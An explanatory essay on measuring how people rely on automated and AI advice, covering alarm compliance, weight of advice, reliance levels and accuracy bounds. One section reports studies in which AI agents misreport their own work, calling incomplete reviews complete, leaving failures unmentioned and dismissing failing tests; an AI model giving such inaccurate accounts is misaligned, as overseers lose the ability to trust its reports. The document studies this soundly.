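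The difference in noticeability therefore can't be the whole explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them less willing to rely on an all-clear. If so, the experiment's rules didn't cause that fear, because they deducted ten points for either kind of error. All four groups would have detected targets better by following the cues alone.

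*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of noticeability, again used simulated drones. It gave 68 participants a collision-avoidance aid and made its false alarms and misses equally noticeable. According to Yamani, who worked on the experiment, it compared a perfect aid with aids that were right 70% of the time. People complied more with the aid prone to misses and relied more on the silence of the aid prone to false alarms. This supports Meyer's distinction but doesn't establish that compliance and reliance are fully independent, because each kind of error can damage one response more and still damage the other to some extent.

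Participants' trust fell by similar amounts whichever kind of error the aid made, so asking people how much they trusted it would not have revealed which behaviour had changed. Yamani also found that lower trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not for their effect on reliance on silence. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, had already concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two independent types of trust.

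The experiments support treating compliance with alarms and reliance on silence as separate responses, but people's experience of false alarms affects both. This doesn't mean designers should always prefer misses to false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe tested two versions of a cockpit traffic alert, each of which made 20 errors across 80 aircraft. One gave ten false alarms and missed ten conflicts, and the other gave 16 false alarms and missed four. Student pilots complied less with the second version, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better on their other task. Dixon and colleagues' alarm gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, so the number of errors probably matters as well as the kind.

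### When an agent reports no problems

So far the clerk's agent has checked other people's invoices, but many agents also report on their own work. A final report with no problems listed is a kind of silence, and its value depends on how often the agent fails and how often it reports its failures.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested coding agents that had to keep building on their own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps and reported gaps in 68% of those failures. In 100 steps, about 14 failures and at most 57 successes would therefore come without a warning. Even if the agent never gave a false warning, about one in five of its steps without a warning had failed. The same calculation gives about one in three for Claude Fable 5.1 and at least three-quarters for Grok 4.7. These figures count a missing report as silence. A manager who assumed that silence from any of these agents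 was as reliable as the 99.9% in the invoice example would miss many failures.

A more capable agent's silence can be more reliable yet give people almost no new information. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents that operate a computer, using the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent solved 290 and never reported failure. When it reported that it had finished a task, it was right 80.7% of the time, barely above its overall success rate of 80.3%. The weaker agent solved 113 tasks and reported failure 142 times. Its reports of success were right only 44.9% of the time, but that was well above its overall success rate of 31.3%. People should still have more confidence in the stronger agent's work, but because it succeeds more often, not because it reported no problem.

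One reason warnings are so poor is that an agent's check can share the mistake it is supposed to find. If the clerk's agent misreads a contract, it may check its work against the same misreading and find nothing wrong. In *FeatureArc* (2026), when coding agents ended a stage passing their own tests, their code also passed hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, an average of 52.9% of those that passed the agent's own final test passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that failed it. The agents' own test results therefore gave almost no information about whether the code would pass the hidden tests, and the agents usually dismissed failures.

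In other cases the agent had the relevant information and left it out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent's final report falsely described the review as complete or didn't mention that it wasn't.

Asking the agent directly may help. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), readers who had only the agents' reports could answer 52.0% of the questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, while those with the full record could answer 92.7%. The agents themselves answered 93.6% when asked. The clerk may therefore learn more by asking "Which delivery notes did you not open?" than by relying on a report that doesn't mention delivery notes.

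Some agents can also hand a decision to a person when they are unsure. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the rule such an agent should follow, which is much like the clerk's. The agent should hand over the decision when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful an error would be and how burdensome it would be to ask. But the language models tested misjudged their own accuracy and differed widely in when they asked for help. If the clerk's firm replaces one model with another, the new model's silence may not mean what the old model's did.

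People may also be slow to learn how far they can rely on an agent's silence. The clerk discovers a false alarm when she investigates it, but she may never discover a forgery that the agent missed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes errors that nothing in the output revealed, and that surfaced only when someone outside the interaction checked the output or acted on it. It also mentions a notification in which Apple Intelligence summarised BBC News alerts about a darts semi-final and reported, before the final was played, that a player had won the championship. A reader who didn't follow darts would have had no reason to doubt it.

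The clerk can find out by checking a random sample of unflagged work. If an agent fails in one out of five unflagged tasks, 20 checks will turn up about four failures, enough to show that she can't rely on its silence. She would need far more checks to confirm that unflagged work is right 99.9% of the time. Even if she checks 100 unflagged invoices and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. If each wrong payment costs $400, a 3% error rate would make a $5 check worthwhile on every unflagged invoice.

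## Measuring how far a person follows a suggestion

Researchers measure responses to numerical suggestions differently from responses to choices. The clerk either investigates a flagged invoice or doesn't, so a researcher can measure her response to alarms by counting how often she investigates. When an agent suggests an amount, she can also move her own figure part of the way towards it, which a count of acceptances would miss. Researchers can use both kinds of measure without knowing the right answer.

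### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (suggestion − first estimate)

Suppose the clerk is estimating how many hours the annual stocktake will take. She first says 40, the agent suggests 60, and she settles on 45. She has moved 5 of the 20 hours between her first estimate and the agent's, so the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had moved to 60.

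The formula, like the judge-advisor system, comes from psychology. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) credits it to *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997). Harvey and Fischer trained people to different levels on a judgement task, then stopped giving them feedback and offered them advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely. A weight slightly above zero may therefore reflect politeness more than a belief that the advice is good.

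The weight is also the suggestion's share in an average. The clerk's 45 is 25% of the agent's 60 plus 75% of her own 40. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models people as combining estimates according to how precise they think each one is. In that model, a person who gives a suggestion a weight of w considers it w/(1 − w) times as precise as her own estimate. The clerk's 0.25 implies that she thinks the agent's figure is a third as precise as hers, and a weight of 0.5 would imply that she thinks them equally precise. A weight of 1 would imply that she thinks the agent's figure is infinitely more precise, which people who simply adopt a suggestion presumably don't believe.

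The first estimate matters because a person's final prediction can be close to a model's for different reasons, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out. If the clerk says 59 hours both before and after seeing the agent's 60, her weight of advice is 0. If she starts at 40 and ends at 59, it is 0.95.

The formula also attributes the whole change to the suggestion. Suppose the clerk remembers the chairs costing about $4,000, the agent suggests paying $4,800, and she pays $4,400 because the delivery note shows that one chair is missing. Her weight of advice is 0.5, although she never averaged the two amounts. Researchers can withhold other new information between the two estimates in a laboratory, but people in an office who take a suggestion seriously often look something up.

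### When the weight misleads

If the first estimate equals the suggestion, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers have to leave out these cases, even though they are where the person and the agent agree most closely.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* warns that the weight is also unstable when the first estimate and the suggestion are close. A clerk who first estimates 59 hours, sees a suggestion of 60 and settles on 61 has a weight of 2. If she settles on 57, her weight is −2. If she had started at 40, a two-hour move toward the suggestion would give a weight of only 0.1.

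According to Schultze and colleagues, values below 0 or above 1 make up less than 5% of cases, and researchers commonly replace them with 0 or 1. This treats a person who deliberately moves away from a suggestion like one who stays put. It can also make a suggestion seem to have influenced people when it didn't. If two clerks both start at 40, ignore the agent's suggestion of 60, and change their estimates to 42 and 38, their weights are 0.1 and −0.1, which average zero. Replacing −0.1 with 0 raises the average to 0.05.

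A more common difficulty is that the weight depends on how far the suggestion is from the person's first estimate. Schultze and colleagues asked 27 students to estimate the distances between European capitals. A computer then produced advice by raising or lowering each student's first estimate by between 5% and 75%, but the students believed it came from an earlier participant who had ranked seventh out of 100.

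When the advice was closest to their first estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time. As the advice got further from it, the average weight rose steeply and then slowly declined, although students changed their estimates by more and more kilometres. The pattern was much the same in a second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in various foods. A researcher comparing two agents could therefore find different weights just because one agent's suggestions are closer to people's first guesses.

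The students who didn't change their estimates may still have used the advice. Their confidence rose most when the advice was close to their own estimate, and the gain disappeared once it was about 35% to 40% away, so they had evidently taken nearby advice as confirmation. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (2021) proposes measuring changes in the probabilities that people assign to all possible answers, as well as changes in their best guess. By that standard, a clerk who changes her estimate from "40 hours, give or take 15" to "40 hours, give or take 5" has used the suggestion, even though her weight of advice is zero.

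The same average weight can also come from very different responses. Suppose ten clerks all start at 40 hours, see a suggestion of 60 and have an average weight of 0.3. They may all have moved to 46, or three may have adopted 60 while seven stayed at 40. If the agent's figure is badly wrong, every clerk in the first case makes a modest error, while in the second case three clerks adopt the agent's full error and the other seven avoid it.

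Real data often look like a mixture of the two. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a poster on judge-advisor experiments, notes that the weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. The average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. Psychologists have taken this to show that people value their own opinions more than other people's, but the many zeros pull the average down.

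Himmelstein and Budescu model the response in two stages. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, and only those who compromise choose how far to move. They reanalysed an earlier study in which people had given more weight to advice from algorithms, and found that the difference came from the first stage. People were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright, rather than moving a little further towards it each time.

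In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies varied widely, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised. Researchers who report an average should therefore show the distribution too.

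*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) uses a simpler split between how often people changed their answer and how far they moved it when they did. People responded more to advice labelled as coming from an AI on tasks about art, cities and census data, but more to advice labelled as human on a task about detecting sarcasm. A finding that people "follow AI more" may therefore depend on both the task and which part of the response a researcher measures.

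### Agreement, switching and reliance level

When the clerk can only pay or refuse, we can't measure how far the decision moved toward the AI's suggestion. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found two common measures for choices like this, each used in eight of the studies. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's.

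*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a more formal measure, the reliance level, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from her own answer. The measure excludes cases where the two match because the person could then be following either the AI or her own judgment.

Suppose three clerks, Anna, Ben and Carla, each make 100 decisions, and none of them abandons an answer that the agent shares.

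| Clerk | Agreed with the agent at first | Switched to the agent's answer | Agreement fraction | Switches as a share of all decisions | Reliance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 12 of 30 | 82% | 12% | 40% |
| Ben | 40 | 24 of 60 | 64% | 24% | 40% |
| Carla | 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 0% | 0% |

When they disagree with the agent, Anna and Ben each switch to its suggestion in two cases out of five. Anna's agreement fraction is higher only because she and the agent agreed more often to begin with. Carla never follows the agent, yet she agrees with it more often than Ben does. To assess whether Anna was right to switch in those 12 cases, researchers separately count over-reliance and under-reliance.

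Researchers define the switch fraction in two ways, and Raees and Papangelis's review contains both. In the main text, they describe it as a share of all decisions, which gives 12% for Anna. In the appendix, they divide by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 40%, the same as her reliance level. The same behavior can therefore be reported as 12% in one paper and 40% in another, so comparing papers requires checking which denominator each one uses.

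Changing the tasks can also distort a comparison. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in speed dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. Groups received different figures for the model's accuracy at the start, such as 60% or 95%, but everyone saw the same 40 events and the same model predictions. Differences in how often the groups matched the model therefore couldn't come from easier cases or more plausible predictions.

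When Yin and colleagues then varied the model's accuracy during the experiment, they also had to change the events and predictions. They could not directly compare trust across those versions, so they designed another experiment to do so. Companies face the same problem if they compare agreement with an agent before and after an update. Agreement may rise because staff follow the agent more, or because the new model more often gives the answer they would have given anyway.

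The reliance level works best when there are only two possible answers. If the clerk is choosing among four suppliers, the agent's suggestion may lead her to switch from her own choice to a supplier that neither of them had proposed. The suggestion has influenced her, but the reliance level counts this as not following it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested these measures on tasks with a fixed right answer and a choice to accept or reject. The measures are poorly suited to an agent's draft contract or plan, and for agents that act, researchers often count approvals and interruptions instead.

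### Asking first or showing the suggestion at once

The weight of advice, the switch fraction and the reliance level all require an answer from the person before they see the suggestion. This is the main reason 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for one. Four studies showed the suggestion at once, including two that used both designs. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) write in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that when the suggestion is shown at once, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given the same answer without it.

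A control group can partly solve this problem. Suppose people without the AI's help choose the same answer as the AI 70% of the time, and people with it do so 82% of the time. The AI then raised agreement by 12 percentage points. If the groups are otherwise alike and the AI drove nobody away from its answer, it changed 40% of the decisions that would have differed from its answer (12 out of every 30). The comparison can't show which people changed their minds, or on which decisions.

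Asking people for a first answer shows researchers what they thought before seeing the suggestion, but it probably makes them follow the suggestion less. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) suggest that people who already hold an opinion give less weight to other people's opinions than to their own. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* supports this with an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, although they had received identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgements.

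People who answer first can also judge the AI by whether it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) used a similar speed dating task in which the screen showed whether the model agreed with each participant's first prediction. For 20 events chosen because most people confidently gave the same answer, different models matched that answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. On ten further events, people who had no information about the model's accuracy relied on it more if it had often agreed with their confident predictions. A clerk who sees the agent's answer before forming her own is less able to make that comparison.

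Showing the suggestion from the start reduces people's effort, because they can skip their own work. They often accept it without checking it, so this design is better suited to studying that behavior.

Some designs fall between the two. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants made a first decision and saw the model's advice only if it differed. In a preliminary test with ten students, nobody had changed a decision that the advice confirmed, so showing such advice seemed redundant. But participants knew the rule, so when no advice appeared, they could infer that the model's advice matched their decision. This might have affected their confidence, though not their final decisions.

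To illustrate their framework, Guo and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment in which people make all 20 decisions alone, then go through the same cases again with the AI's recommendations. The delay may weaken people's attachment to their first answers, especially if they forget some of them. But they have still thought about every case, which a busy clerk may not have done. Experiments in which people decide first therefore probably underestimate reliance in an office where the agent's answer is already filled in.

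### Telling ignoring from rejecting

Someone who never reads a suggestion and someone who studies it and rejects it both score zero on weight of advice and count as not switching. Guo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the person has consulted the AI's recommendation before deciding. They argue that reliance is difficult to conceive of otherwise.

Outside the laboratory, people may not read every suggestion, and this affects how the acceptance rate should be calculated. Suppose Anna accepted 12 of the 30 suggestions that differed from her own answer, but never opened 10 of the 30. She accepted 40% of all 30 suggestions, but 60% of the 20 she read. Her employer might respond to the lower figure by trying to make the agent more persuasive, when it would do better to put the suggestions where she will see them.

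The simplest remedy is to record whether people open a suggestion. Kuo and colleagues' programming assistant recorded whether people opened a notification, closed it or left it alone. This record is most informative if the suggestion stays hidden until the person asks for it, because someone who never asks cannot have considered it. If the notification shows the whole suggestion, a person may read and reject it without clicking.

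Response time also helps show whether a person considered a suggestion. A clerk who refuses a two-page proposal one second after opening it has not read it. A long delay is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been on the phone. Response time can also show that people checked a suggestion before acting on it, which counting their decisions would not show. In Dixon and colleagues' joystick experiment, slow responses to true alarms suggested that students were looking at the gauge first.

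Eye tracking can add to these records, as with the physicians in camera-equipped glasses, though gaze is hard to interpret. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) used a webcam to track the gaze of eight chess players, each of whom shared control of the white pieces with an AI. On every turn, the player chose to be either the "brain", which named a type of piece, such as a knight, or the "hand", which decided how to move a piece of that type. The AI took the other role.

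Across 381 choices, players' gaze ranged more widely over the board before they changed roles than before they kept the same one. They may have been thinking harder, since the positions also differed in complexity. A model that combined gaze with other signals, such as time and the difficulty of the position, predicted role changes only moderately well, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 1 means it caught every change with no false alarms. The experiment did not record whether players considered the AI's choice of piece, which they couldn't reject in the "hand" role.

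The chess experiment more directly measures delegation, because each choice of role shows which part of the decision the player wanted to hand over. Before the game, players said which role they would prefer with partners of different strengths, but only three of the eight then behaved as they had said. Participants' stated choices of AI advisor in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* may also differ from what they would do in practice.

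Recording whether a person chooses to consult the agent also captures a step that most advice experiments leave out. *Seeking advice* observes that research has largely focused on how people use advice once they have it. An experiment that shows every participant a suggestion can't measure how many would have asked for it. Suppose the clerk opens the agent's queue for half of her invoices and accepts every suggestion she finds there. Her weight of advice in such an experiment would be 1, even though the agent would have no influence on half of her work.

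Looking something up before disagreeing is better evidence of a considered rejection than gaze or time. A browser extension like the one Yazan and colleagues used could record some of this checking. Changes in confidence can also help, since a person who becomes surer of her answer after seeing a similar suggestion has evidently taken it in. Unchanged confidence is weak evidence that she ignored the suggestion, because she may have read it and found it worthless.

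A stated reason is the clearest evidence that a person rejected a suggestion rather than ignored it. When developers told a coding agent that its comment was wrong and explained why, they clearly had not ignored it. A firm could require a reason for every refusal, but that would change the behaviour it wanted to measure, because a clerk with three hundred invoices to get through might find it easier to click "approve" than to explain a refusal.

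## Measuring whether the response was right

Anna at first disagreed with the agent about 30 of her 100 invoices, and she switched to its answer in 12 of those cases. Her reliance level of 40% doesn't show whether she was right to switch. The switches could have corrected 12 mistakes or introduced 12 new ones. To find out, a researcher needs to know the right answer for each invoice.

### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

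When a person decides, sees a suggestion and decides again, the first decision, the suggestion and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of labelling these combinations. They call them the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

| First decision | Suggestion | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
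|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
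| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

In ten of the 22 experiments, researchers take the traditional view and compare only the suggestion and the final decision. Accepting a wrong suggestion is over-reliance, rejecting a right one is under-reliance, and everything else is appropriate. The label doesn't depend on any decision made before seeing the suggestion, so this view also works when people see the suggestion from the start.

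Another ten experiments use the appropriateness view, which comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023). Like the reliance level, their measure covers only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first, which leaves four combinations. They doubt that "reliance" is the right word when a person ends up rejecting an answer that she and the AI had shared.

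Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view, which only two of the experiments use. It labels each combination separately, using "beneficial" if the final decision was right and "detrimental" if it was wrong. "Over-reliance" means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, even when the AI's is better. A clerk who lets the agent correct her mistake therefore shows "beneficial over-reliance", which would be a contradiction in most other papers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses "over-reliance" more narrowly than the dominance view or most other papers, only for someone who abandons a right answer for a wrong suggestion.

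The choice of view can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Anna and the agent disagreed in 30 cases, and the agent was right in 20 of them and Anna in the other ten. She adopted 11 of the agent's 20 right suggestions and one of its ten wrong ones. In the other 70 cases they agreed from the start, but in seven of those both were wrong.

On the traditional view, Anna seems to accept too much. She accepted eight of the agent's 17 wrong suggestions (47%) and rejected nine of its 83 right ones (11%). But in seven of the eight cases of over-reliance, she had made the same mistake before she saw the suggestion. Among suggestions that differed from her initial answer, she accepted only 10% of the wrong ones and rejected 45% of the right ones. This makes her seem too stubborn, and training her to be more sceptical would have made things worse.

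Schemmer and colleagues think this distinction also matters ethically. A doctor who abandons a correct cancer diagnosis because of an AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed the cancer anyway. But leaving out the cases where the person and the agent agree excludes errors that still lose the firm money, and the agent may have contributed to some of them. People grow more confident when a suggestion matches their own estimate, so Anna might have looked again at some of those seven invoices if the agent had not confirmed her answer.

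### Two rates

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the four remaining combinations with two rates. Casolin and colleagues write them out as formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = right suggestions adopted after a wrong first decision / all right suggestions that followed a wrong first decision

relative self-reliance = wrong suggestions resisted after a right first decision / all wrong suggestions that followed a right first decision

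Ideally, both rates are 100%. Anna's are 55% (11 of 20) and 90% (9 of 10). The table compares her responses with three other ways of handling the same 30 disagreements.

| Response | Switches | Right suggestions adopted | Wrong suggestions resisted | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every suggestion | 30 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 20 |
| Anna | 12 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 20 |
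| Switch 12 times at random | 12 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 14 |
| Keep every first decision | 0 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 |

Someone can reach 100% on the first rate by accepting everything, or on the second by accepting nothing, so neither rate is enough alone. Accuracy alone isn't enough either. Five of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported how often people were right after an initial disagreement, and by that measure Anna and the clerk who accepts everything tie at 20 out of 30. The number of switches doesn't distinguish Anna from someone who switches at random.

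When people switch without regard to who is right, the two rates add up to about 100%, as they do in every row except Anna's. Hers add up to 145%, so she can tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. An intervention that raises one rate and lowers the other by the same amount has changed how willing people are to switch, but hasn't made them better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

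In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, with 200 participants, explaining the AI's suggestions raised the first rate and had no detectable effect on the second. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would have missed the increase. This is a risk because 13 of the 22 experiments in the review reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance.

Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios instead. The first divides the odds of wrongly keeping one's own answer by the odds of rightly switching, and the second divides the odds of wrongly switching by the odds of rightly keeping one's own answer. Over all 100 of Anna's decisions, the first is (9/91) / (11/89), or 0.8, and the second is (1/99) / (9/91), or 0.1. Values below 1 are good for both. These ratios are harder to interpret than the rates because they depend partly on how many cases the person and the AI agreed about. The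 second should also detect clerks who accept everything, but calculating it for them requires dividing by zero.

Like the reliance level, all these measures fit two-option tasks best. Von Felten and colleagues used Schemmer's rates with 46 people who had to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and found that people relied on the AI less appropriately when its training data contained too many dengue cases. With three options, a participant who saw the right suggestion but switched from one wrong disease to another would count as having relied on herself.

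### How acceptance limits accuracy

Without a first decision, there are only four outcomes, because the suggestion is right or wrong and the person accepts or overrides it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) use these outcomes to work out how acceptance relates to accuracy.

Let p be the share of suggestions that are right, r the share that the person accepts, and a the share that are both right and accepted. Then the share that are right but not accepted is p − a, the share that are wrong but accepted is r − a, and the share that are wrong and not accepted is 1 − p − r + a.

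| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | a | p − a | p |
| Suggestion wrong | r − a | 1 − p − r + a | 1 − p |

If there are only two options, overriding a wrong suggestion always produces the right answer. The share of right final decisions is then

accuracy = a + (1 − p − r + a) = 1 − p − r + 2a

None of the four shares can be negative. So a can't be larger than p or r, and it can't be smaller than zero or p + r − 1. Putting these extremes into the formula gives the limits:

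|p + r − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |p − r|

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) describe the idea in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a person who accepts suggestions at the given rate, regardless of whether the suggestions are right.

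| Acceptance rate | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Accepting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 100% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 56.7% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

A person who accepts two-thirds of the suggestions may be right every time or only a third of the time, so the acceptance rate reveals very little. At 90% it reveals much more. She overrides ten suggestions in 100, which can at best raise the number of right decisions from about 67 to 77, and at worst reduce it to 57. (Jakubik and colleagues print 43.3% to 77.7% for this case, which doesn't follow from their reasoning.)

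The last column shows why better accuracy doesn't prove better judgement. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, people can become more accurate just by accepting more of its suggestions. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two interventions can look equally effective even when one made people override the AI more and the other made them override it less.

The limits also imply that a person can do better than the AI only if she accepts more than a share 2p − 1 of its suggestions, where p is the share that are right. If the agent is right 95% of the time, a clerk who overrides more than 10% of its suggestions will do worse than the agent alone. Even if she catches all five mistakes in every 100 suggestions, she also overrides more than five that were right.

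A simpler way to write the same relationship is

accuracy = AI's accuracy + wrong suggestions overridden − right suggestions overridden

where both kinds of override are shares of all decisions. With two options, overriding therefore pays only if more than half of the overrides are justified.

The result of Jakubik and colleagues' pilot experiment was almost exactly at that break-even point. They asked 121 people without special expertise to approve or reject 12 loan applications, with an AI whose recommendation was right for eight of them. Participants accepted 81.6% of the right recommendations and overrode 35.1% of the wrong ones. Overall, they accepted 76% of recommendations, and at that rate their accuracy could have been anywhere from 43% to 91%. Their actual accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 66.7% for accepting every recommendation.

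The participants had some ability to spot mistakes, since accepting 76% of the suggestions at random would have made them right only 59% of the time. But they introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

The pilot also shows how two groups can have similar accuracy but respond to recommendations differently. Participants who saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each option accepted 71% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62% among those who saw only the recommendation, but they also accepted more of the right ones (84% against about 80%). The two groups' accuracy was almost the same, at 65.5% and 65.9%. With so few participants, the difference in accepting wrong recommendations could be due to chance.

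Jakubik and colleagues expected accuracy to lie near the middle of the possible range, and in their pilot it did. When people accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right, the middle of the range is the AI's own accuracy. People's accuracy then equals the AI's only if half of their overrides are justified, and there is no general reason to expect that.

### More overrides of right suggestions than of wrong ones

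In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed used-car listings to 240 people in Germany and Austria. Each listing had photographs, technical details and an asking price. Each person judged whether 16 prices were reasonable or too high, and could see a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1 from the start. Three car experts had independently determined the right answers. The researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right about exactly 75% of them.

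The AI's verdicts were right in 75% of decisions and wrong in 25%. Participants overrode 30.5% of the verdicts. They overrode a right verdict in 20.8% of all decisions and a wrong one in 9.7%. They accepted a right verdict in 54.2% and a wrong one in 15.3%.

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 54.2% | 20.8% | 75% |
| AI wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% | 25% |
| Total | 69.5% | 30.5% | 100% |

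The participants were right in 63.9% of their decisions (54.2% plus 9.7%). They would have been right in 75% if they had accepted every verdict without looking at the car. Only about a third of their overrides were justified, and they needed half to be justified to match that 75%. They still did somewhat better than chance, since random overrides would have been justified a quarter of the time and left them with an accuracy of about 60%.

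This comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If accepting a wrong verdict is more than about 2.1 times as bad as overriding a right one (20.8 divided by 9.7), the participants' overrides were worth making. Someone about to spend her savings on an overpriced car may reasonably consider accepting a wrong verdict that much worse, because she can usually find another car if she wrongly turns down a fair offer.

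Mishra and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they see how an AI reached its verdict. One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, a third also saw written explanations, and a fourth saw both additions. Accuracy was 61.8% with the verdict alone and 66.9% with both additions.

Most of that improvement came from people accepting more verdicts. Between those two groups, acceptance of right verdicts rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong verdicts that people overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The two figures add up to 111.6% in the first group and 112.8% in the second, so the second group was hardly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they call accuracy "appropriate reliance", so a reader who sees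 only that it went up could easily think people had learned to spot errors.

When the AI's two separate assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered overrides of wrong verdicts from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them made almost no difference when they disagreed. But agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right in this experiment, because the researchers had made it right 75% of the time whether its assessments agreed or not.

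The participants received a fixed fee and never learned whether they had been right, so they had little reason to try hard and no chance to find out how good the AI was. The results for wrong verdicts come from only 16 listings. Since everyone saw the AI's verdict from the start, we can't calculate Schemmer's two rates or say whether the participants would have done better or worse alone.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

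If the participants had accepted every verdict, they would have been more accurate, but their over-reliance, counted case by case, would have risen from 15.3% of decisions to 25%. Guo and colleagues see this kind of conflict as a flaw in the usual definition. Researchers often find that people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow the AI more. But when the same researchers label individual cases, they may find that most of the losses come from accepting wrong suggestions, which suggests following it less.

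Case-by-case labels depend on the outcome, which the person didn't know when she decided. Suppose the clerk and the agent disagree about whether to pay 100 invoices. The agent is right about 54 of the 60 typed invoices but only eight of the 40 handwritten ones. Nothing else on the invoices shows who is right. The clerk's best policy is to follow the agent on typed invoices and her own judgment on handwritten ones, which makes her right 86 times. A researcher who labels each case separately will still count six as over-reliance and eight as under-reliance.

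Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this point. They say that if an AI's errors are random, and so undetectable, people should always follow the AI when it is better on average and never when it is worse. They designed their two rates for tasks where many errors follow a pattern people can learn. Most tasks probably have both kinds of error, and the rates don't distinguish mistakes the clerk could have caught from ones she couldn't.

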